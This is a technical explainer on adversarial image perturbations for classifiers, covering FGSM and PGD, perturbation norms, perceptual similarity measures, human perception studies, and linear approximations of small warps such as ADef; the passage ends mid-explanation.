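# Adversarial image perturbations derived from transformations: visibility against attack strength

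## What does it mean to turn an image transformation into a small added perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an image that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer. The usual kind is additive, meaning that the attacker computes a number for each pixel value and adds it to that value. A person sees the same picture as before. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2013.

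Ordinary edits, such as a slight tilt, a blur, a colour shift or a photo filter, can also sometimes mislead a classifier. These transformations move pixels, average them or recompute their colours, so they do not look like additions. But the output is still an image of the same size, so one can subtract the original from it and call the difference a perturbation. Researchers who derive perturbations from transformations start from this difference and study when an added pattern can mislead a classifier as a warp or filter does, and whether people notice the pattern less.

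### Images, scores and gradients

A computer represents a colour image as an array x of C × H × W numbers, with C colour channels (red, green and blue), H rows and W columns. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers trained on ImageNet, has 150,528 of these numbers. Image files usually store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers tend to divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, which is why they quote perturbation sizes as fractions such as 4/255.

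A classifier turns x into one score, or logit, for each category it has learned. The softmax function converts the scores z₁, …, z_D into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_D)),

and the category with the highest probability is the answer. A loss L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on an image whose correct label is y. The common choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, which is 0 when the correct label gets probability 1 and about 4.6 when it gets probability 0.01.

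An attack leaves the classifier's trained parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss that training lowered. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL, which is a list of 150,528 slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one pass.

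### From the gradient to an attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the simplest attack by linearisation, that is, by replacing the loss near x with its first-order (Taylor) approximation. For a small perturbation δ, and writing g for the gradient,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_nδ_n.

Suppose no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. Then the sum is largest when every entry uses its full allowance in the direction of its own slope:

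δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The estimated gain is ε · n · m, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a slope. A larger image raises n without changing ε, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size achieves far less because its effects on the output mostly cancel. On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a network of the time, with ε = 0.007, which matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

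The linear estimate gets worse with distance from x, so a single long step can land badly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) ).

α is the step size, and Π returns the image to the nearest point in the allowed set. If the allowed set limits how much each pixel value can change, Π clips every value to within ε of the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better, and PGD has been a standard benchmark since.

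Both formulas need a definition of "small". Two are common:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δ_i|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_n²)

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a faint change across the whole image can have the same L2 norm as a drastic change in a few places. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1, and so does changing just 37 values from 0 to 1. The perturbation budget ε is normally a cap on the L∞ norm. An attacker can either fix the budget and maximise the loss within it, or look for the smallest δ that causes a wrong answer. Modas (2022) describes both versions in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, and adds that a norm only approximates what people can perceive.

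Researchers then report an attack success rate, which *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines as the percentage of adversarial examples that cause a misclassification. Some studies count only images that the classifier classified correctly before the attack, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

### Attackers and defenders

The formulas above assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can therefore compute ∇ₓL. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), acknowledges that this assumption is very strong and says the main reason for making it is to test a system against the worst case. An attacker without the parameters may have to use a transfer attack, computing δ on a surrogate classifier and then using it against a different one. This often works because networks with different designs and different training data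 tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples.

Adversarial training is the practice of training a classifier on adversarial images, generated afresh as training proceeds, with their correct labels attached. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over a maximum,

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

in which the inner problem is the attack and the outer one is ordinary training of the parameters θ.

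Purification processes an image to remove adversarial changes before the classifier receives it, without retraining the classifier. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add a little random noise to the image to obscure the perturbation, then remove the noise with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

A defence's measured accuracy depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In 2017, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks. A purifier should also be tested against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, which has to take its gradient through both the purifying step and the classifier.

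### The transformation residual

Let T be any transformation that returns an image of the same size. Then

T(x) = x + (T(x) − x).

The term in brackets is the transformation residual, an additive perturbation like any other. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018), a paper on adversarial warps, notes that any transformation of an image has this form. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) starts instead from a general transformation φ, requires ‖φ(x) − x‖ ≤ ε, and recovers the usual attack as the special case φ(x) = x + δ.

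Any transformed image can be written as the original image plus a residual, so this form alone doesn't show that a transformation is useful for an attack. That depends on whether the residual is small and whether an attacker can find one that raises the model's loss without much computation.

Transformations that look equally harmless can leave residuals of very different sizes. Brightening a picture by 2% changes no value by more than 0.02, or about 5/255. Shifting it sideways by one pixel makes values along a sharp vertical edge between black and white jump from 0 to 1, the largest change possible. If the edge runs the full height of a 224-pixel image, the L2 norm of the residual is about 26, more than four times that of a 4/255 change to every value. Hardly anyone would notice the shift, which is why Alaifari and colleagues measure a warp by how far it moves the pixels rather than by the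 norm of its residual.

A small residual may also be useless to an attacker. To first order, the residual r = T(x) − x changes the loss by the sum of g_i times r_i, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The residual from an arbitrary tilt or tint need not align with this gradient. The sum can easily be negative, which means the classifier does better. The attacker therefore has to choose the transformation's settings carefully or adjust the residual to align more closely with the gradient.

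FGSM picks 150,528 numbers freely, while a rotation has a single angle. An unrestricted attack can already choose any residual that fits within the budget, so at equal ε, restricting it to residuals from transformations can only weaken it against a known classifier. Any benefit from imitating a transformation must come from making the change less visible, transferring better to other classifiers, or surviving a defence.

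### Three routes to a useful residual

One route linearises the transformation itself. Give T a list of parameters θ (an angle, say, or a displacement for every pixel) such that θ = 0 leaves the image unchanged. For small θ,

T_θ(x) ≈ x + Jθ,

where J records how fast each pixel value changes as each parameter moves. For a small sideways shift, J is just the slope of the brightness across the picture, so the perturbation Jθ vanishes in flat areas such as clear sky and concentrates at edges. Putting Jθ in place of δ in the linearised loss gives a gain of (Jᵀg) · θ. A single gradient computation therefore shows which way to push the parameters. The approximation holds only while the shift is small compared with the detail in the image. ADef uses the same chain of derivatives to find its warps, in repeated small steps.

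Another method keeps the transformation exact and searches over its parameters, raising the loss step by step much as PGD does with the pixel perturbation δ. *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients* (2020) describes this method for warps. A flow field assigns each pixel a displacement, and bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, fills in values at positions between grid points. The weights depend simply on the displacement, so gradients can pass through the interpolation to the flow field.

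Some transformations have no usable gradient. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and a commercial photo app may not expose its code. The attacker then needs a surrogate gradient, a substitute for the missing one. A surrogate can also be used when the classifier's own gradient is unavailable. The attack library documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) can estimate that gradient from multiple predictions by the classifier.

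The remaining method trains a neural network to output the perturbation directly. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) does this with a network called FilterFool. Training penalises the network when its output differs from the residual of a chosen photo filter (the difference between the filtered image and the original) and when the classifier still labels the perturbed image correctly.

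These routes produce different kinds of output. Searching over exact parameters yields a genuinely transformed image, whose residual is its difference from the original. Linearisation and trained networks can yield an added pattern that only resembles a transformation's effect. An attacker can clip such a pattern to any budget, but clipping the residual of a real rotation generally produces an image that is no longer a rotated photograph.

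### Resembling a transformation and surviving one

A perturbation that looks like a transformation is easy to confuse with one that keeps working after somebody transforms the image. The second property matters when a photograph gets resized, printed or photographed again. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) measured how often various image transformations destroyed the effect of ordinary attacks. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built survival into the attack with a method they called Expectation Over Transformation. It maximises the average, over randomly drawn transformations t, of

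log P(target label | t(x + δ)).

In this formula, t transforms the image after δ has been added, whereas a transformation residual comes from applying T to the clean image. The resulting δ need not look like a rotation or a blur. On 1,000 ImageNet images, randomly transformed versions of the adversarial image received the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. A 3D-printed turtle made with the same method was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Athalye and colleagues generally needed a larger perturbation to withstand a wider range of transformations.

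### Imperceptible changes and natural ones

In this literature, "hard to notice" means either imperceptible or natural-looking. People cannot detect an imperceptible change even with the original beside it. A natural-looking image passes as an ordinary photograph, although people would notice the change if they compared it with the original. A warm vintage filter, for example, is natural-looking but not imperceptible. Similarity measures such as SSIM and LPIPS compare an image with its original, so they are more relevant to imperceptibility.

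Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make finer distinctions, separating indistinguishable changes from content-preserving ones, which may be obvious as long as the subject stays recognisable, and from inputs that need only look unsuspicious. They also doubt that real attackers often need their changes to be invisible. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match must get past an automated copyright filter, but the viewers are on the streamer's side and will put up with odd cropping or a re-filmed television screen.

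That criticism is aimed at security research, but people also study these attacks to test robustness and to protect photo privacy. Machiraju and Balasubramanian generated fog that shifted a steering model's output by an average of nearly one radian, close to 60 degrees. The fog is easy to see, but the test is fair because a human driver would steer the same way with or without it. Appearance matters more in photo privacy, since the person sharing a picture wants it to look good while a classifier misreads it. Shamsabadi and colleagues describe a setting in which 60 of 365 scene categories count as private and the perturbation moves a photo's predicted label out of that group.

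## How is it decided whether a change to an image can be seen?

The direct way to test whether people notice a perturbation is to show them the images, but a program that adjusts an image hundreds of times cannot ask people at every step. Researchers therefore estimate visibility with a number computed from the pixels. The most common choice is the norm of the perturbation, which predicts visibility poorly.

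### Equal norms, unequal looks

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. If 8/255 is added to every value, the picture gets slightly brighter, and hardly anyone would notice without the original for comparison. If a coin toss instead decides whether 8/255 is added to or subtracted from each original value, the picture looks grainy, especially in smooth areas such as sky or skin. Both examples assume that no value is close enough to 0 or 1 for the change to push it out of range.

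Every value has moved by 8/255 in both versions, so both have an L∞ norm of 8/255 and an L2 norm of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. A norm depends only on the sizes of the changes, so shuffling them around the image or flipping their signs doesn't change it. Human vision is much more sensitive to differences between neighbouring pixels than to a small change in overall brightness.

Conversely, a one-pixel shift can produce a large norm but be hard to see. The mismatch is greatest for black and white vertical stripes that are each one pixel wide. The shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, but a viewer still sees the same fine stripes. The L∞ norm of the change is 1 and the L2 norm is 388, the largest values possible for an image of this size.

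Attackers can distribute changes across an image in many ways within the same norm limit. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) fixed the limit on the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and also capped the change to any single value. With caps of 32/255 or less, attacks on ordinary classifiers kept a median of 97% of their success. The largest single change fell by a median of 80%, and the perturbations spread over nearly three times as many values.

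### The case against Lp norms

L∞, L1 and L2 are Lp norms, and researchers usually group L0, the number of changed pixels, with them. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

The one-pixel shift shows that a change doesn't need a small norm to be hard to see. Sharif and colleagues discuss slight rotations and shifts that changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in a tiny photograph, some by 0.87 or more. An attacker who searches only among changes with small norms will miss these images, and a defence trained only on such changes may fail against them.

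To show that a small norm isn't sufficient either, they ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 thumbnails, which were either handwritten digits or CIFAR10 photographs. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw ordinary adversarial images, designed to mislead only the network. A third saw images that were a similar distance from the originals but were altered to mislead people as well. For the digits, a team member made these by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's output. For the photographs, a program steered the attack towards low structural similarity with the original. The table gives the share of labels that participants got right.

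| Size of the change | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: just under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A limit on the norm can allow both an image that people read correctly and one that they mistake for something else. But the limits used for the photographs were loose. An L∞ norm of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times the 8/255 common in later work, and an L2 norm of 6 on such small images means a typical change of about 28/255 per value. Sharif and colleagues accept that tighter limits might rule out images that mislead people. They also asked people what each image showed, not whether it had been altered, so an image with a plainly visible pattern would have counted as similar to the original if people could still recognize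 what it showed.

Distances between ordinary handwritten digits support the same conclusion. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, found an L2 distance of only 3.21 between a 7 and a 9. Under L0, L1 and L2, some pairs of different digits were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

### PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and NIQE

Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, starts from the mean squared error, MSE, which is the average of δ_i² over all n values. For values from 0 to 1,

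PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE),

in decibels, with higher values for smaller errors. Since MSE equals ‖δ‖₂²/n, PSNR is just the L2 norm on a different scale, adjusted for the size of the image. It has the same blind spot: the brightened picture and the grainy one both score about 30 dB, and the shifted stripes score 0.

Authors also disagree about how high the PSNR has to be for a change to be invisible. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* puts the limit of human perception at 40 dB, while *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting* uses 30 dB as the accepted threshold. The squared error at 30 dB is ten times that at 40 dB. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, that amount is about 2.5/255 at 40 dB and about 8/255 at 30 dB.

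The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images x and y in small overlapping windows and averages the results. In each window,

SSIM = (2μ_xμ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)],

where μ is the mean brightness, σ² the variance (a measure of contrast) and σ_xy the covariance, which is high when both images get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants, usually C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009 on this scale, keep the ratio stable in dark or flat windows. Identical images score 1.

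SSIM distinguishes the brightened picture from the grainy one. In one colour channel of a flat mid-grey patch, adding 8/255 to every pixel gives an SSIM of 0.998, while the coin-toss noise gives 0.48. The same noise gives 0.99 in a strongly textured patch with a standard deviation of 0.2, which fits what people see, since grain is harder to see in texture.

But a small movement can lower SSIM sharply. The shifted stripes score close to −1, the lowest possible value, because light and dark have swapped places. Sharif and colleagues report an SSIM of only 0.36 between a photograph of a horse and a slightly transformed copy. Conversely, a portrait and a version with another person's face swapped in scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 between the same portrait and a noisy copy.

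Learned perceptual image patch similarity, LPIPS, compares what a pretrained neural network computes from each image. *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives the formula as

LPIPS(x, y) = Σ_l (1 / H_lW_l) Σ_{h,w} w_l ‖φ̂_l(x)_{h,w} − φ̂_l(y)_{h,w}‖₂².

Here φ̂_l(x)_{h,w} is the list of features that layer l of the network computes at position (h, w), after normalisation, and H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width. The weights w_l are learned from human judgements of similarity. LPIPS tends to agree with people better than SSIM does, but it has no built-in threshold for visibility. For the images in *RAID* (2025), a set of attacks on detectors of AI-generated pictures, mean LPIPS rose from 0.09 at a budget of 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, while SSIM fell from 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.47. *RAID* does not describe even the weakest of these perturbations as imperceptible, because a low distance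 does not show that people cannot see the change.

LPIPS is itself computed by a neural network, and *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) points out that optimisation can attack quality measures just as it attacks classifiers. If an attacker minimised LPIPS while making an image, a low LPIPS score is weak evidence that people would see no difference.

Unlike the other three measures, NIQE, the natural image quality evaluator, does not need the original image. It subtracts the local average brightness at each pixel and divides by the local contrast. In ordinary photographs the resulting values follow a characteristic distribution, which noise, blur and compression distort. NIQE fits curves to these values and to the products of neighbouring ones, then summarises the fitted parameters across many patches by their mean ν and covariance Σ. The score is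 the distance from the same summary, ν₀ and Σ₀, for a collection of undistorted photographs:

NIQE = √[ (ν − ν₀)ᵀ ((Σ + Σ₀)/2)⁻¹ (ν − ν₀) ].

Lower NIQE scores mean that an image's statistics are more natural. NIQE subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel, which cancels any uniform brightening. It therefore measures naturalness rather than whether a change can be seen, and it can't detect that someone has replaced the subject of a photograph. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), adversarial images averaged between 4.90 and 5.74 depending on the attack's settings, compared with 5.64 for clean images, so some attacks produced images that scored better on average than the originals.

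These measures can rank the same attacks differently. *Anti-I2V* (2026) compares six ways of perturbing photos to prevent people from turning them into fake videos. Its own method, which works in a colour space that separates lightness from colour, had the lowest SSIM of the six, 0.80, but a better LPIPS than three of the others. *Anti-I2V* attributes the low SSIM to colour changes that people hardly notice but that alter the red, green and blue values a lot. Perceptual colour distances are designed to correct this mismatch. Because measures can disagree, *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* reports nine side by side, which guards against picking a flattering one but doesn't replace human judgement.

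### What a test with people measures

Human tests also give differing results. In three recent studies, participants picked out perturbations with a budget of 8/255 about 61%, more than 80% and 27% of the time. The studies used different attacks and images, and also gave participants different tasks.

In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers saw pairs of face photographs, each an original and its perturbed copy, and had to say which was perturbed. They were right 61% of the time when the perturbation size was 8/255, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and did no better than guessing at 4/255.

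*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports the figure above 80%, from a survey of 330 people who judged single photographs of birds. A majority already detected the perturbation at 4/255. Participants had help with a task that would otherwise probably be harder than comparing pairs. They first saw examples of strong and weak perturbations, and each bird then appeared in five versions, one clean and four perturbed, so they could compare versions from memory. Since four in five images were perturbed, a tendency to answer "perturbed" would also have raised the detection rate. Even so, the survey counts against the 30 dB threshold, because no perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can have a PSNR below 30 dB.

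The 27% is from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), in which people labelled 50 single images, half of them perturbed, as "perturbed" or "clean". At a budget of 16/255 they caught 42%. A rate like this means little until one knows how often people also call clean images perturbed. Psychologists combine the two rates into a sensitivity score,

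d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If people flag 27% of the perturbed images and 27% of the clean ones, d′ is 0 and they can't tell them apart. If they flag only 2% of the clean ones, d′ is about 1.4, and they can tell fairly well but are cautious about saying so. A forced choice within a pair largely avoids this problem, because participants have to pick one image however cautious they are.

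The same work also reports a test in which each participant saw 40 perturbed images, ten from each of four attacks, and had to select the 20 most perturbed. Participants selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. The test can show which attack is most conspicuous, but because participants had to select half the images, the average selection rate would be 50% whether all four attacks were obvious or none could be seen.

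Extra answer options change the result too. *IAP* (2025), which hides an adversarial patch in part of an image, let 28 participants answer "both look clean" or "both look adversarial" when comparing a clean image with an attacked one. They identified the attacked image only 4.2% of the time, against 94.5% for an older patch attack. The contrast between the attacks is convincing, but the 4.2% is not comparable with a 50% guessing rate, since an unsure participant could answer "both look clean" instead of guessing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) asks people to name what a badly degraded picture shows and includes a "Cannot tell" button, which helps separate recognition from lucky guesses. However, people may press it when they have a faint impression that a forced choice would have picked up.

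What a test measures depends on how the question is worded and whether viewers see the original image. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) shows each image for two seconds and asks viewers to rate its artifacts from 1 to 5. The attack alters the lighting on a face, and viewers could notice unusual lighting without considering it an artifact, so the ratings show whether a picture looks damaged. Showing an image without its original tests something closer to naturalness than to imperceptibility, which a comparison with the original would test.

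The most careful of the recent studies, *SCOOTER* (2025), tests single images. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues asked 346 people to each rate 50 real and 50 attacked photographs from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They screened participants for colour blindness and inattention. To conclude that images were indistinguishable, they required positive evidence that the average ratings of real and attacked images lay within 0.2 points of each other. Other studies commonly make the mistake of drawing that conclusion from a test that found no significant difference, but a small study can miss a real difference.

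They tested six attacks, three that recolour images and three that use diffusion models, and none met that standard. The closest averaged −0.52, against +0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment, and the worst averaged −1.69 against +1.03. These attacks have no limit on their norm, and they targeted an adversarially trained network, which may have required larger changes. The participants also knew that they were looking for edits. Automated measures would not have revealed the problem, because the attack with the lowest human rating got the best combined score on eight of them, most of which compare whole sets of images.

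### Whether small perturbations sway human choices

A person may fail to report a perturbation and still be influenced by it. In 2018, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed perturbations against ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbation budget was 32/255, enough for people to notice. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to interrupt visual processing. Participants then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

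Any added pattern might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same perturbations upside down. People made more mistakes with the upright version. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, and borderline for spiders and snakes. In another condition, neither answer was correct. Participants might, for example, see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the targeted category more often than chance for all three pairs of categories. The researchers do not claim that the perturbations fooled people who had time to look.

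Later studies disagreed about how much people and networks respond to the same features. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably predict the labels machines gave to many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement between people and machines to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, made easier by the short list of possible answers. With different images and answer options, agreement fell to near chance.

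Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two perturbed versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Three experiments, with nearly 400 people each, ruled out different explanations:

- One compared a cat photo perturbed to look more cat-like to networks with one perturbed to look less so. The question is natural, but people might simply prefer the sharper picture.
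- Another used a photo of something else and compared a perturbation towards "cat" with its mirror image. This equalises the size of the changes but not necessarily how visible they are.
- The remaining experiment compared perturbations towards two different wrong categories and varied which category it asked about. People's choices changed with the question, which a general preference for sharper or noisier pictures cannot explain.

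In all three experiments, people made the choice that the networks predicted more often than chance, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points on average, and the effect grew with the perturbation budget. It was still detectable at 2/255. At that budget in the third experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to compute the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time. When participants only had to name what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16/255.

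## When can a small warp be replaced by adding pixel changes?

Adding a warp's residual to the original image reproduces the warp exactly, but computing the residual requires carrying out the warp. Linearisation estimates the added pattern from the original image alone, and the estimate is good as long as no point moves by more than a fraction of a pixel. At sharp edges, the pattern often exceeds a normal perturbation budget, even when the movement is far too small to see.

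### The image's slope times the displacement

Write x(u) for the brightness of a grey image at position u. Let τ(u) be the displacement there, a pair of numbers for the movement across and down the picture. The warped image takes its value at u from the nearby point u + τ(u) of the original. To first order,

x(u + τ) ≈ x(u) + ∇x(u) · τ(u),

where ∇x(u) is the slope of the brightness in the two directions. Unlike the loss gradient ∇ₓL, it has nothing to do with the classifier. Subtracting the original leaves the added pattern:

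δ(u) = ∇x(u) · τ(u).

The pattern is therefore faint in flat areas and strong at edges. It depends only on movement across an edge, since sliding a straight edge along itself changes nothing. A colour image has a separate slope for each channel, but all three channels normally share one displacement.

This approximation predates adversarial examples. *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1998) used it in a program that identifies handwritten digits by comparing them with stored examples, so that a slightly shifted or rotated digit would still count as close to the original. The paper replaced the transformed versions of a digit P with the straight line P + αT, where α is the amount of movement and T is the rate at which each pixel changes as α grows. With several such lines combined, the program still matched a "3" correctly after a shift of five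 pixels. With ordinary pixel distance, it began to confuse the "3" with other digits after a shift of two.

Simard and colleagues also explain why the straight-line approximation soon becomes inaccurate. As an "8" moves upwards, some pixels switch between black and white several times, and a straight line cannot reproduce these reversals. They blurred the digits first so that edges changed gradually over several pixels, which made the approximation hold for longer movements. For digits of 16 × 16 pixels, a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel worked best. More blur closed the lower loop of a "5" and turned it into a "6". An attacker can blur less freely, since people may notice.

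Even a small rotation can exceed the limit. Turning a 224-pixel image by one degree moves its corners about 2.8 pixels, which is too far for the linear estimate wherever the corners contain fine detail.

### A row of four pixels

Take a row of pixels with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Between the second and the third, the brightness rises by 0.6 per pixel. Now let every pixel take its value from a point 0.25 pixel to its right. The second pixel becomes

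0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.35,

a change of 0.15, or about 38/255. The others stay as they were if the row continues at 0.8. A movement of a quarter of a pixel, which hardly anyone would notice, has therefore used nearly five times a budget of 8/255. Turning the calculation round, 8/255 is about 0.031, and 0.031 / 0.6 allows a shift of only about 0.05 pixel at this edge.

For a shift of 2 pixels, the formula gives 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.4, which is brighter than white. The true value is 0.8, because the second pixel takes the value of the fourth. The formula is right up to a shift of one pixel, where the edge ends, and overshoots for larger shifts.

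The slope also depends on which way the row moves. If the second pixel takes its value from the left instead, it stays at 0.2, so its slope is 0.6 on one side and 0 on the other. Interpolation creates a kink like this at many pixels, and software must use one slope. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) describes the gradients from bilinear interpolation as poor and replaces them with a linearisation based on several sampled points.

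The quarter-pixel pattern can be scaled down or clipped to fit the budget. Scaling the whole pattern to about a fifth amounts to moving everything by 0.05 pixel. Clipping changes the pattern only at hard edges. Where brightness rises by 0.1 from one pixel to the next, a quarter-pixel shift changes the value by 0.025, which is within 8/255, so clipping has no effect there. The clipped pattern therefore matches an uneven warp that moves soft edges by 0.25 pixel and hard ones by less.

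### The cost of staying warp-like

An attacker who adds pixel changes freely can push every pixel in its most damaging direction. Under a warp, the slope of the image limits how much each pixel value can change. As a simplified example, suppose the warp moves pixels only sideways, the loss gradient at two pixels is (0.5, −1.0), the image slopes there are (0.6, 0.05), and the budget is ε = 0.03.

The free attack adds 0.03 to the first pixel and subtracts 0.03 from the second. To first order, it raises the loss by

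0.03 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 1.0 = 0.045.

A warp that moves each point by at most 0.05 pixel can change the first value by 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 and the second by only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Its gain is

0.03 × 0.5 + 0.0025 × 1.0 = 0.0175,

about 39% of what the free attack achieves. The loss is twice as sensitive to the second pixel, but that pixel lies in a nearly flat area and there is little brightness nearby to move into it.

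This warp is already a generous example because it moves the two points in opposite directions. If both had to move together, as in a shift of the whole picture, the change at the second pixel would offset part of the gain from the first, and the total would drop to 0.0125. A displacement of 0.6 pixel at the second point would change that pixel by the full 0.03 and bring the gain back to 0.045, if the slope stays the same over that distance. The warp therefore falls short here because of the limits on displacement and smoothness.

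Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, made this relationship exact by calculating the lowest and highest values that each pixel can take under any warp below a given size. They wanted to prove that no such warp could change a network's answer. Between four neighbouring pixels, bilinear interpolation has the form A + Bv + Cw + Dvw, where v and w are the coordinates. Its extremes always lie on the boundary of the region that the pixel can reach, so they can be found by checking a short list of points.

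For a grey image, every warp within the displacement limit gives pixel values inside these ranges. Because each pixel has its own displacement, any combination of values inside the ranges also comes from some warp within the limit. Limiting only the displacement is therefore the same as limiting the additive change at each pixel separately, with large changes allowed at edges and none in flat areas.

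But many of these warps are jagged. With a limit of 0.5 pixel, the row above can become 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8. To produce it, the second pixel has to take its value from half a pixel to the right and the third from half a pixel to the left, so two neighbours move in opposite directions. Shifting the whole row by half a pixel changes only one of them, giving 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 or 0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8. Ruoss and colleagues found that jagged movements of up to one pixel can make a picture look pixelated, so they also limited how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ.

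This restriction rules out many damaging patterns. For one small network on CIFAR10, with displacements of up to 0.4 pixel in each direction, 38% of the images could be proved safe from every warp and 69% from very smooth ones. A failed proof does not mean that an attack exists, and the gain depends on the proof method. On a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the share of images proved safe rose from 6% to 77% with a fast method, but only from 89% to 99% with a slower, more precise one.

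Colour restricts warps further, because each position has three colour values but only two displacement numbers. For a 224 × 224 photograph, a warp has 100,352 numbers to choose, compared with 150,528 for an additive attack. Clipping each channel separately can therefore produce colours that no warp could. An attacker can loosen this restriction by warping only the colour channels, not the lightness.

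### ADef: a linear estimate that produces a true warp

ADef, the 2018 attack by Alaifari and colleagues, uses the linear estimate to calculate which way each part of the image should move. Let f be the score of some wrong label minus the score of the correct one. While the classifier is right, f is negative, and ADef searches for a small warp that raises f to zero.

The chain rule gives the effect of moving each point. A displacement changes the pixel value at a rate set by the image's slope, and the pixel value changes f at a rate set by the classifier's gradient. Multiplying the two, and summing over the colour channels, gives

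D(u) = ∇f(u) ∇x(u),

a pair of numbers for each position. D is large only where the picture has an edge and the classifier is sensitive to it.

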